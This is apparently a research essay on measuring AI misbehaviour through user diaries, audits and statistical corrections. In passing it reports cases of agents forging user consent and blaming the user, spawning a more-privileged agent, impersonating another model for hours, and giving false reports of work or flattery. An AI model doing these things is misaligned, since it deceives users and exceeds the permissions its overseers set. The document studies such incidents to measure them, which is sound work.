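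Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to use the registry to estimate failure rates or the risk of deploying an agent. The registry does not count the sessions that went well. They note that NASA gives a similar warning about its voluntary aviation reports, which cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend. Overlap between the registry's sources does not solve the problem, because the researchers did not sample those sources at random and events that nobody disclosed appear in none of them.

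Governments have begun to open their own reporting channels. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from AI developers and the public. Only serious incidents qualify, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that lied to its user about updating 15 files would not qualify. A combined total would also mix mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from the public.

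### What a public report can prove

One authentic post, like a true diary entry, can prove that a behaviour occurs in real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a case in which Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and then told the user that the user had sent it. In another case, a Gemini agent restricted to planning reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change files. In a third case, an agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, and instead pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

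Public posts can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that few researchers would have thought to list on a diary form, such as an agent forging its user's consent. Posts are good at revealing these cases because so many people use these systems for so many purposes, and because people most want to share the strangest incidents. That same preference distorts estimates of how often incidents happen.

Confirming an incident still requires checking the individual case, even when a model gives it a high score. The matplotlib incident is convincing because the volunteer whom the agent attacked published his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not include behaving that way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to chats hosted by the AI company impossible to fake, which makes them better evidence than screenshots, but these links do not cover agents that work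 outside a chat window.

Some cases remain uncertain even after careful reading. One screenshot appeared to show Claude hiding its reasoning from a second model that was meant to summarise it for the user. The researchers could not verify the screenshot, so they treat it as an idea for laboratory experiments.

Public reports can reveal only behaviour that users can see. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear example on X of a model whose stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and suggest that users may be unable to spot one. Researchers have observed this behaviour in the laboratory, so the lack of clear examples on X is not evidence that it doesn't occur in everyday use.

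## How to design a diary that can support a rate

Unlike public posts, a diary can give a rate if researchers also count the sessions without an entry and search some of them for incidents the diarist missed.

The protocol proposed here combines methods that other studies have tried separately. To show how much work it involves, suppose researchers recruit 500 users for 14 days and each has 40 sessions with an AI system, for a total of 20,000 sessions. The examples use the same figures as before, 1,000 incidents and 360 diary entries, of which 288 are true, and assume at most one incident and one entry per session.

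### Whom to recruit and what they should record

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the whole population. This keeps people who are eager to complain about AI from dominating the study, but it is expensive. A quota sample is cheaper, because researchers accept volunteers until they have a fixed number from each group. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used quotas for age, gender and race. An incident diary should also have quotas for the products people use, the tasks they do and whether they delegate work to agents, since these probably affect how much misbehaviour they encounter.

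Most people have far fewer than forty sessions in a fortnight. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a median of about 0.25 conversations a day, or 3.5 a fortnight, in one group of established ChatGPT users. At that pace, collecting 20,000 sessions would take about 5,700 people. A study with 500 people therefore has to recruit heavy users, and the rate it measures applies only to their sessions.

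Diarists also need a short list of what to record, because few people could keep 23 kinds of failure in mind for two weeks. Each item needs an example and a similar case that doesn't count.

| Behaviour | Record | Don't record |
|---|---|---|
| False report of work | It reports running tests that it never ran | It runs the tests but misreads the result |
| Exceeding permission | It deletes files when asked to list them | It deletes the files the user named |
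| Ignoring an instruction | It edits a text marked "do not change" | It takes an unclear request the wrong way |
| Flattery instead of information | It praises a plan and leaves out a loss it has calculated | It praises a plan and points out the loss |
| Invented evidence | It claims to have read a source that doesn't exist | It gets the date of a real source wrong |

A sixth option, "something else", lets diarists record unexpected behaviour that the other five don't cover. Mittal and colleagues also excluded outages and general complaints such as "the agent is annoying". The same exclusions would prevent many false entries in a diary.

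### Counting sessions automatically

Software should count the sessions, because users would have to count them from memory. It can do this without reading anyone's conversations. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific work that always records how many sessions and messages each user has, but records the text only if the user agrees. Each record includes the user's current consent setting, and the software that collects the records removes the text if the user has not consented.

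Researchers must set the rule for where a session ends before the study starts. People often return to an old conversation with a new task, which could be counted as the same session or a new one. If the software splits half of 20,000 sessions in two, it will count 30,000, and 1,000 incidents will give a rate of 3.3 per 100 sessions instead of 5.

The session count also has to cover every AI product in the study. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 312 of 408 ChatGPT users said they used another AI service more than once a month. If diarists record incidents from all their chatbots but the software counts only ChatGPT sessions, the rate will be too high.

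### One tap now, details later

When diarists notice an incident, they tap a button. The app saves the time, the product version and the whole transcript, then asks for details that evening. A single tap is less of a burden than a long form, and because the app saves the whole session, no data is lost if diarists tap late. If they discover a false report three days later, the app should let them tap the old session in a list.

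*DiaryHelper* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of automatic recording. For two weeks, 12 people aged 22 to 28 kept a diary about work and private life on Slack, a messaging service. They worked unaided for one week, and for the other a program read each entry and suggested the time, place, people, activity and mood, which they could correct. Half used the program in the first week and half in the second.

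Participants made 105 entries without the program and 104 with it, although they said it made them more willing to record events. It did help them describe those events in the interview at the end of each week. The researchers scored each description for detail, and the average rose from 5.20 without the program to 6.63 with it, out of 10.

That result is weaker than it looks. The score measured how much detail people gave, not whether the detail was true, and participants could look at the program's summary while they talked. The statistical test treated the 209 entries as independent, although they came from only 12 people. The experiment gives some reason to expect automatic recording to produce fuller entries, but no reason to expect it to produce more entries.

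It also suggests a limit on what software should fill in. The program's preselected place and activity were right only about 60 percent of the time, and one participant admitted to checking its suggestions less carefully once they seemed good. An incident diary can safely fill in the time and version from the system's records. It shouldn't suggest whether or how the AI misbehaved, because users might accept the suggestion without thinking.

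### Asking about sessions without an entry

To distinguish sessions with no incident from those where the user forgot to record one, the app asks about sessions picked at random: "Did anything on the list happen in 'Holiday budget', today at 10:40?" Half the users get 4 prompts over the fortnight and half get 12, which covers 4,000 of the 20,000 sessions. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) is a precedent for asking about specific conversations, as it pairs real AI conversations with what the users were thinking.

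Naming the session stops users from choosing the one they remember best. If they report an incident they never tapped, they noticed it but did not record it. These answers must stay separate from ordinary entries, or the group with 12 prompts would seem to encounter more misbehaviour.

*Ecological Momentary Assessment in Behavioral Research* shows how much random and daily prompts can add to self-started reports. For 12 months, 150 people reported their temptations and lapses and also answered both kinds of prompt. On 23 percent of days, they said in the evening that they had left at least one temptation or lapse unreported. Self-started reports fell from 5,055 in the first six months to 2,294 in the next six, while the share of random prompts answered fell only from 88 to 85 percent. People may have had fewer lapses to report, but they kept answering random prompts more consistently than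 they kept starting reports themselves.

A diary should ask as many questions after a "no" as after a "yes". *Using Digital Technologies in Clinical HIV Research* describes a daily phone diary of sexual behaviour in which people who reported no partners answered 38 questions and those who reported five could get 748. Participants tended to report fewer partners than they had. The paper suggests asking fewer follow-up questions after "yes" and adding general questions after "no". In an AI diary, users who answer "yes" could get four questions about the incident, and those who answer "no" could get four about the task, including whether they checked the result, which would show how reliable their "no" is.

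Contact from researchers can discourage honest answers more than a long form does. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a high rating of suicidal thoughts led staff to check on the participant. Of 81 people who recalled having such thoughts during a survey, 48 later said they had understated or concealed them. AI incidents are far less sensitive, but interviewing only people who report incidents would still give them a reason not to. Researchers should choose sessions for interviews at random, from both those with diary entries and those without.

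Pay should not depend on the number of entries. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues paid every participant a fixed $300 for an estimated 15 hours, to avoid encouraging excessive use. An incident diary should also set no minimum number of entries. At the same rate of $20 an hour, a two-week diary that takes four hours to keep would cost $80 per participant, or $40,000 for 500 participants. Paying a bonus for answering prompts does no harm if participants earn the same amount for "yes" and "no".

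### Reviewing sessions with and without entries

Two reviewers independently read the transcript of every session with a diary entry, along with an audit sample of 1,000 sessions chosen at random from those without one. They don't know which sessions had entries, which week a session comes from or which version of the AI was in use. Otherwise they might look harder for misbehaviour in sessions with entries, or expect less of it after an update.

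Mixing the two sets also makes the reviewers' work less monotonous. In the example, the 19,640 sessions without entries contain 712 incidents, so the audit sample should contain about 36. People tend to miss things that turn up so rarely. In the combined pile of 1,360 transcripts, about 324 contain an incident, or roughly one in four.

Even careful reviewers sometimes disagree. In Mittal and colleagues' study, two researchers separately labelled 95 Reddit posts without seeing an AI model's labels. Their average agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, and they settled their differences by discussion. In a diary study, the reviewers should first agree on what the AI did. After the fortnight, the researchers show that finding to the user and ask whether the AI's behaviour was acceptable. They have to do this for sessions with and without entries.

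Researchers may want AI models to help with the reading. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best single system caught 71, and all systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An agent's failure to mention a skipped file is also an omission, so AI reviewers might miss it too. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

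### Randomising how much people record

Researchers can randomly assign people to 4 or 12 prompts to test whether more prompts change how they use the AI, which the transcripts would show, or only how often they tap to report an incident. If people with 12 prompts tap more often, but reviewers find misbehaviour equally often in both groups' sessions, the extra prompts have made people notice or report more of it.

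This comparison still lacks people who keep no diary. Participants who haven't started their diaries can fill that gap at little extra cost if everyone shares transcripts from the first week but starts a diary at a different time. Sharing transcripts may also change behaviour. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that people use AI differently in experiments than in private, and this design cannot measure that difference.

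### Staggering the start dates

If all 500 users start on the same day, a fall in entries in the second week could come from diary fatigue or from a better AI. Researchers can tell these causes apart by randomly dividing the users into five groups of 100 that start a week apart.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st diary week | 2nd diary week | | | | |
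| B | no diary | 1st diary week | 2nd diary week | | | |
| C | no diary | no diary | 1st diary week | 2nd diary week | | |
| D | no diary | no diary | no diary | 1st diary week | 2nd diary week | |
| E | no diary | no diary | no diary | no diary | 1st diary week | 2nd diary week |

Suppose that in week 3, group C, in its first week of keeping the diary, taps 2.0 times per 100 sessions, and group B, in its second, taps 1.6 times. Both groups are using the same AI in the same week, so the difference comes from how long they have kept the diary. An update then arrives, and in week 4 group D, now the first-week group, taps 3.0 times and group C taps 2.4 times. Second-week diarists still tap a fifth less than first-week diarists, but both rates have risen by half. Fatigue can't explain that rise, but news coverage could, so researchers would need to check whether reviewers also found more misbehaviour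 in the transcripts.

Random assignment is important for measuring the effects of taking part in a study. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a survey of Austrian voters, looked for these effects by comparing people who had completed different numbers of rounds. This comparison is harder to interpret because people who stay in a survey for years may differ from newcomers in other ways.

AI products can easily change during a two-week study. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to wildly different symptoms for different users in spring 2026, although the underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic fixed one problem on 10 April, then on 16 April added an instruction that harmed code quality and withdrew it on 20 April. A diary that ran from 9 to 22 April would have covered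 all three events. Each change reached different users at different times, so the date alone doesn't show which version someone was using, and a diary study needs to save the product version and settings with every session.

### Planting errors to measure noticing

Planting errors lets researchers measure directly how often users notice them, because the researchers know what each error is. On each of the last two days, 250 randomly chosen users do a small task set by the study. For example, they ask the AI to correct 12 dates in a list. The software replaces the AI's answer with a prepared reply that leaves one date wrong and reports that all 12 are correct. The error does no harm because nobody relies on the list. Researchers leave these 500 sessions out of the main count.

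These users must agree beforehand that some tasks may contain deliberate errors, though the consent form need not identify those tasks. Afterwards, the researchers show them each planted error and ask whether they noticed it. People may claim to have noticed more than they did, so the researchers should first ask about one error that they never received.

Planted errors may differ from real misbehaviour. Airports have the same problem when they test security staff with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Staff at that airport detected 88 percent of the inserted weapons, but may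 have found some because they looked artificial. In an AI diary study, researchers also can't harmlessly delete a database or bypass a security control, so planted errors cannot measure how often users notice the most severe incidents.

Planted errors can also make people more watchful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of the displays. Students found it more often when the researchers added displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. In a second experiment with two target letters, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Planting false claims that work is finished might therefore make users better at spotting such claims but not flattery, which would distort the mix of incidents they record.

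Withholding feedback until the end would not solve this, because Becker and colleagues traced the benefit mainly to the target seeming more common. Errors may also put people off using the AI. Anthis and colleagues let people watch an AI tool do ten tasks and then bid for the chance to use it. Those who saw five errors bid 21 cents on average, compared with 27 cents for those who saw one.

Planting the errors in the last two days keeps them from affecting the first 12 days of the diary, but the warning in the consent form could make people watchful from the start. The other 250 users get no planted errors and no warning. If the warned users tap more often in the first 12 days, the difference estimates the warning's effect. The measured noticing rate is still best applied only to mild errors in set tasks. It could be too high, because users have been warned, or too low, because they have little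 reason to check a list of dates they don't need.

### Consent, other people and employers

A diarist who shares a conversation may disclose details about people who have not consented. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection described an agent that disclosed customers' names and reservation times. A transcript attached as proof would disclose them again. Removing the user's name is not enough to make a transcript anonymous. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated about 138,000 conversations. The researchers left out the file with profile details, but warned that the conversations themselves might still identify people.

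The study should therefore remove names automatically before anyone reads a transcript, restrict access to the reviewers and delete the text after review. Users should also be able to withhold a session. The software should still count that session and ask for a broad reason, such as "health" or "work", so that the researchers know how much they have not seen. Five of the 12 people who tried DiaryHelper had privacy concerns, even though they were recording ordinary events.

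Employees often can't consent on their employer's behalf, so researchers need the employer's agreement to read conversations about work. AI companies also have secrets to protect. CDT, an American technology policy group, notes that competitors could use leaked outputs to copy a company's product (CDT, 2024). Leaving out work sessions is the simplest solution, but it could greatly change the result. Suppose that 12,000 of the 20,000 sessions are for work and contain 840 incidents, while the other 8,000 contain 160. A study of private use alone would find 2 incidents per 100 sessions instead of 5. A better option is for reviewers to work inside the employer's system and take out only their verdicts.

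Researchers can instead ask people to donate conversations they have already had, which is cheaper and cannot affect how those people behaved. In one large project, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year. But donors who choose what to share can leave out whatever embarrasses them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which uses donated chats with AI companions, acknowledges this bias.

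The AI Observatory, launched in 2026, pools conversations from earlier projects whose users had consented. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* reports that it has 24,521 conversations from seven datasets, covering 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025. It gives outsiders a source that no AI company controls. But it averages only about five conversations per user, the seven datasets come from different studies, and reviewers of old conversations usually can't ask the user what was acceptable.

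Researchers can also study conversations without reading them. The donation tool in *LLMs as Oracles* uses an AI model to analyse people's chat histories and does not store the conversations. Anthropic let three outside groups each study about 250,000 Claude conversations through a tool designed to protect privacy. Both methods expose users less than a diary with saved transcripts does. However, with either method, two human reviewers could not independently read the same session, and nobody could compare it with a diary entry.

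### What each saving costs

| Saving | What the study loses |
|---|---|
| Recruit volunteers without quotas | Grounds for applying the rate to other users |
| Let users estimate their sessions | A reliable denominator |
| Replace the one-tap entry with a full form | Entries from the busiest users |
| Drop the random prompts | A way to tell a forgotten incident from an uneventful session |
| Pay per entry | Assurance that entries are not padding |
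| Use one reviewer who knows which sessions had entries | Evidence that the verdicts don't depend on who gave them or on the user's complaint |
| Drop the audit sample | Sensitivity, and with it the true rate |
| Start everyone on the same day | A way to separate fatigue from a change in the AI |
| Give everyone the same prompts | A measure of what extra recording does |
| Drop the planted errors | A direct measure of noticing |

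Planted errors are the best thing to cut first, because they are hard to make realistic and apply only to mild incidents. Cutting the number of users saves less work than it seems. Going from 500 users to 100 would leave the diary with about 72 entries, but would reduce the transcripts reviewers have to read only from 1,360 to 1,072.

If each reading takes 15 minutes, two reviewers need 680 hours for the full study, 500 of them for the audit sample. Reducing the audit to 200 sessions would save 400 hours, but those sessions would contain only about seven incidents, far too few for a separate estimate for each kind of misbehaviour. If money runs short, researchers should drop the staggered starts before they shrink the audit, and claim a rate for the fortnight but not a trend.

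## How to correct the counts statistically

Suppose the diary study and the review are finished. The 500 users had 20,000 sessions and made an entry in 300 of them, and reviewers confirmed 240 of those entries. Reviewers also read an audit sample of 1,000 of the 19,700 sessions without an entry and found 30 incidents. Each session contains at most one incident. The planning example assumed a known total of 1,000 incidents, but now the researchers have to estimate the total from these figures.

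### From 300 entries to 831 incidents

Dividing entries by sessions gives a raw rate of 1.5 percent. That rate includes 60 false entries and leaves out every incident the diarists missed. Removing the false entries lowers it to 1.2 percent.

The audit supplies the missed incidents. Reviewers found an incident in 3 percent of the audited sessions, and because they drew those sessions at random, about the same share should hold for all 19,700:

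missed incidents = 19,700 × 30/1,000 = 591

all incidents = 240 + 591 = 831

rate = 831/20,000 = 4.2 percent

sensitivity = 240/831 = 0.29

| | Incident | No incident | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No entry | 591 | 19,109 | 19,700 |
| All sessions | 831 | 19,169 | 20,000 |

*The figures for "no entry", and the totals that depend on them, are estimates.*

Statisticians call this double sampling. Researchers use a cheap measure on everyone and an expensive one on a random part of each group. *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* describes an Australian survey that used this method, with interviews of 1,825 people whom a screening tool had flagged as likely to have a psychosis and 164 whom it had not.

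Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 30 incidents in the audit, because each one represents 19.7 incidents in the total. The standard error of the 3 percent rate is √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000) = 0.0054, and multiplying it by 19,700 gives 106 incidents. The 95 percent interval for the total, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is 623 to 1,039 incidents, or 3.1 to 5.2 percent of sessions. The diary's sensitivity could be from 0.23 to 0.39. Estimates for single kinds of misbehaviour are much less precise. If three of the 30 incidents were flattery, the estimate would be 59 missed cases, with an interval from 12 to 172.

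The diary makes the estimate of the overall rate only slightly more precise. If reviewers had ignored the diary and read 1,300 sessions chosen at random from all 20,000, the interval would have been plus or minus 217 incidents instead of 208. But they would have found only about 54 incidents, compared with 270 from the diary and audit together. A diary is therefore mainly useful for collecting real cases, with the user's account of each, and a researcher who wants only a rate could do without one.

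Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, applied the same estimator to breast cancer recurrences. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Researchers checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 19 unreported recurrences. Scaling up the 19 and adding the 64 gave an estimate of 161.5 recurrences, with an interval from 130 to 204. The random sample alone gave a similar estimate but a wider interval, from 113 to 206. The hospital reports helped more than the diary does here because they covered about 40 percent of the estimated recurrences.

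### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Researchers who can't afford an audit can still correct the counts if they know the diary's accuracy from an earlier study. They can use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it. The formula requires the diary's sensitivity, *S*, and its specificity, *C*, which is the share of sessions without an incident that have no entry. In the example, *C* is 19,109/19,169, or 0.9969.

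Entries come either from incidents that diarists recorded or from uneventful sessions that they wrongly reported. If *R* is the true rate, the raw rate *p* is therefore:

*p* = *S* × *R* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *R*)

Solving for *R* gives:

*R* = (*p* + *C* − 1)/(*S* + *C* − 1) = 0.0119/0.2857 = 4.2 percent

The answer matches the earlier one because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same audit. It is not independent confirmation.

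The formula becomes unstable when *S* + *C* is close to 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. At exactly 1, diarists are as likely to make an entry after an uneventful session as after an incident, so the entries contain no information about the rate. In the example, the denominator is 0.29, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by about 3.5.

For rare incidents, specificity causes more trouble than sensitivity, because uneventful sessions are so numerous.

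| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 99.69% | 4.2% |
| 99.0% | 1.8% |
| 98.5% | 0% |
| 98.0% | −1.9% |

A negative rate means that the assumed specificity is too low for this diary, since it implies more false entries than the total number users made. A small earlier study can't estimate specificity precisely. Even if it found no false entries in 100 uneventful sessions, the true specificity could be as low as 97 percent.

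In Edwards and colleagues' own example, the corrected rate depends heavily on a single test result. A rapid test was positive for HIV in 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3 percent. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7 percent if none of the 32 had tested positive, and about −1 percent if two had. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three cases, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero.

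### Two incomplete sources

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that an automated detector scans all 20,000 sessions and finds 300 incidents that reviewers confirm, 120 of which are also in the diary. The diary thus contains 40 percent of the detector's incidents. If it contains 40 percent of all incidents, then 240 is 40 percent of the total:

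240 × 300/120 = 600

Chapman's version of the formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to reduce bias in small samples, gives 599, with a 95 percent interval from 540 to 657. That interval is much narrower than the audit's and excludes the audit's estimate of 831.

The calculation assumes that the incidents the detector finds are no easier for users to notice than the rest, but they probably are. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI judge that checked conversations with a food-ordering agent. The judge did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than on faults that required comparing several turns, such as a wrong item in the basket. A customer would also notice a reply in the wrong language more easily.

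The following invented split shows how this lowers the estimate. Within each group, the diary and the detector catch incidents independently of each other.

| | Real incidents | In the diary | Found by the detector | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 331 | 190 | 190 | 109 |
| Inconspicuous | 500 | 50 | 110 | 11 |
| All | 831 | 240 | 300 | 120 |

The formula gives the correct counts, 331 and 500, when applied to each row, but it gives 600 instead of 831 when applied to the totals. Together, the diary and the detector find 420 incidents and miss 411, but an estimate of 600 implies that they miss only 180. Researchers could fix this by sorting incidents into groups before using the formula, but they can't be sure that they have sorted by everything that matters.

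If both sources tend to capture the same cases, the estimate is best read as a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* assumes that doctors would miss milder cases of whooping cough, and uses an estimator designed to give a lower bound. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources to test whether two of them depend on each other. A third source helps little if it also captures mostly conspicuous incidents.

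Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. He replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down the software that delivered two logs, so that both lost records. He then compared the logs with a record of what the agents left behind, such as changed data and sent messages. After he set aside 23 runs for technical faults, the 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277. With the two logs alone, it did so in only 10 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Because the same outage had hit both logs, their overlap gave little information about the actions missing from both.

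Random selection removes this problem. As Doerfler and colleagues point out, a random sample is no more likely to include incidents that the other source catches than ones it misses, so an audit sample is a valid second source even if the diary is unrepresentative. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after voluntary reporting has closed, so that being chosen can't affect whether someone reports.

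### When entries rise at a constant rate

Suppose the researchers repeat the study three months later. The AI again misbehaves in 831 of 20,000 sessions, but users have learned what to look for, and the diary's sensitivity has risen from 0.29 to 0.40. Confirmed entries increase 38 percent, from 240 to 332. Dividing the new entries by the old sensitivity gives about 1,150 incidents and a rate of 5.7 percent, so the AI appears to misbehave more often when users have only become better at noticing it.

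Reusing an old correction can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for the first model but only 1.09 for the second, barely better than guessing. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using accuracy figures measured on only one of them, one comparison showed the wrong model as better, with high confidence. Incident diaries face the same risk whenever an update makes the AI's misbehaviour easier or harder to notice.

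Each period therefore needs its own audit. Even then, small changes are hard to detect. With 1,000 audited sessions in each period, the standard error of the difference between the two totals is about 144 incidents, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 280, a third of the total. Halving that margin would take four times as many audited sessions in each period.

### Severe incidents that nobody recorded

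Suppose that none of the 300 entries describes a severe incident, such as an agent bypassing a security control. Statisticians often use the rule of three here. If an event occurs in none of *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, because with a higher rate, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5 percent. For 20,000 sessions, this upper limit is about 1 in 6,700.

The rule assumes that the diarists would have recorded every severe incident. If they record each one with probability *S*, a session produces an entry about a severe incident with probability *R* × *S*. The chance of no such entry in *n* sessions is about e^(−*nRS*), which equals 5 percent when *nRS* is 3. The upper bound is therefore:

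*R* = 3/(*n* × *S*) = 3/(20,000 × 0.29), or about 1 in 1,900

The true bound is probably even higher, because 0.29 is the diary's sensitivity for incidents of all kinds, and participants in Mittal and colleagues' study expected severe failures to be harder to notice.

If reviewers would recognise any severe incident and found none in the 1,000 sessions they audited, the audit puts an upper bound on the rate of severe incidents, even if diarists never notice them.

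| Sensitivity for severe incidents | Bound from the diary | Bound from the diary and audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0.29 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 650 |
| 0 | none | 1 in 340 |

A sensitivity near zero is a realistic possibility. Zhang and colleagues studied a system whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. An uncorrected rule of three would have put the failure rate below 3 percent, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so it could not have flagged most of those defects.

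### Adjusting for who took part

The 4.2 percent applies to the sessions in the study, and other users may use AI differently. Suppose 16,000 of those sessions were with agents and 4,000 with ordinary chatbots, but agents account for only 40 percent of sessions in the population of interest.

| | Sessions | Confirmed entries | Incidents in the audit | Estimated incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
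| Agents | 16,000 | 220 | 27 | 752 | 4.7% |
| Chatbots | 4,000 | 20 | 3 | 79 | 2.0% |

Weighting each rate by that session type's share of the population gives 0.4 × 4.7 + 0.6 × 2.0, or 3.1 percent. This is the same as counting every agent session as half a session and every chatbot session as three.

Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. More than a third of the weighted estimate depends on chatbot sessions, in which the audit found only three incidents. The weighted rate would have been 2.5 percent if the audit had found one and 4.0 percent if it had found six. Researchers who plan to weight their results should therefore audit more sessions from the groups that the study under-represents.

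In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 19 of 244 women refused an HIV test, and those who refused tended to be younger and better educated. The researchers used four such characteristics to estimate each woman's probability of taking the test, then weighted those who took it by one divided by that probability. The weighting changed the estimate only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. Such weights can adjust only for characteristics that researchers have measured. If people who distrust AI both check its work more and refuse to share transcripts, weighting by age and product won't correct for their absence.

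### Many sessions from the same user

The interval from 3.1 to 5.2 percent is valid for the 20,000 sessions in the study, regardless of which users they came from. Applying it to other users takes more care, because sessions from the same user tend to be similar. Someone who gives an agent wide permissions may have an incident every day, and 40 sessions from that person provide less information about other users than one session from each of 40 people.

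The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*

Here *m* is the number of audited sessions per user, and *c* is the correlation between sessions of the same user. If *c* is 0.1, auditing two sessions from each of 500 users gives a design effect of 1.1, which widens the audit's part of the interval by 5 percent. Auditing 20 sessions from each of 50 users, the same total, gives a design effect of 2.9 and widens it by 70 percent. It is therefore much better to audit a few sessions from each of many users. An Austrian survey, *Mental health problems in Austrian adolescents*, drew few pupils from each of 345 school classes and had a design effect of about 1.

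Diary entries cluster too, so the simplest way to get an interval for the whole estimate is a bootstrap. A computer draws 500 users at random from the 500 in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate from all their entries and audited sessions. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method, resampling scientific papers instead of users. In each round it also redrew the sensitivity and specificity, because they were also estimates.

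### Decline over the days of the diary

Diary fatigue lowers sensitivity as the study goes on, so a single figure of 0.29 averages better and worse days. Suppose reviewers audited 500 sessions from each diary week.

| | First diary week | Second diary week |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Entries | 188 | 112 |
| Confirmed entries | 150 | 90 |
| Incidents in the audit | 13 | 17 |
| Estimated incidents | 405 | 426 |
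| Sensitivity | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Confirmed entries fell by 40 percent, but the estimated number of incidents hardly changed. The two sensitivity estimates are rough, because chance could easily produce the difference between 13 and 17.

Thirty incidents are far too few to estimate sensitivity separately for each of 14 days. A model in which sensitivity declines smoothly requires estimates of only the starting level and the daily rate of decline. In this example, sensitivity falls by about 8 percent a day. If participants start on different dates, the model can also include the calendar week and the version of the AI.

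The model also has to allow for large differences between users. Viana and colleagues had the same problem with patients in their nine-centre study of seizure diaries, where many counts were zero and others were very high. They used a negative binomial model, which allows counts to vary more than counts of independent random events would, and gave each patient a separate baseline. Researchers could use the same model for AI diaries and adjust for the number of sessions, so that heavy users don't appear to meet more misbehaviour just because they use AI more.

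Without an audit, a statistical model of the diary entries can correct only for the decline in recording since the first day. If diarists recorded 40 percent of incidents on that day, scaling up the later days to match would still leave out 60 percent of incidents.

### Letting a model read the rest

An AI model can read all 19,700 sessions without an entry, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference corrects for them using a smaller set of human verdicts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains the simplest form, in which researchers take the model's estimated rate and add the average difference between the human and model verdicts on the same sessions (human minus model).

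Suppose the model flags 5 percent of the 19,700 sessions. In the audit sample it flags 50 sessions, while reviewers find incidents in 30, of which the model flagged 24. The corrected rate for sessions without an entry is:

5.0 percent + (30 − 50)/1,000 = 3.0 percent

This again gives 831 incidents in total, but the margin of error is 217, slightly larger than the 208 from the human verdicts alone, because the model's 26 false alarms add more noise than its 24 correct flags remove. Song and colleagues warn that the simple method doesn't always improve precision.

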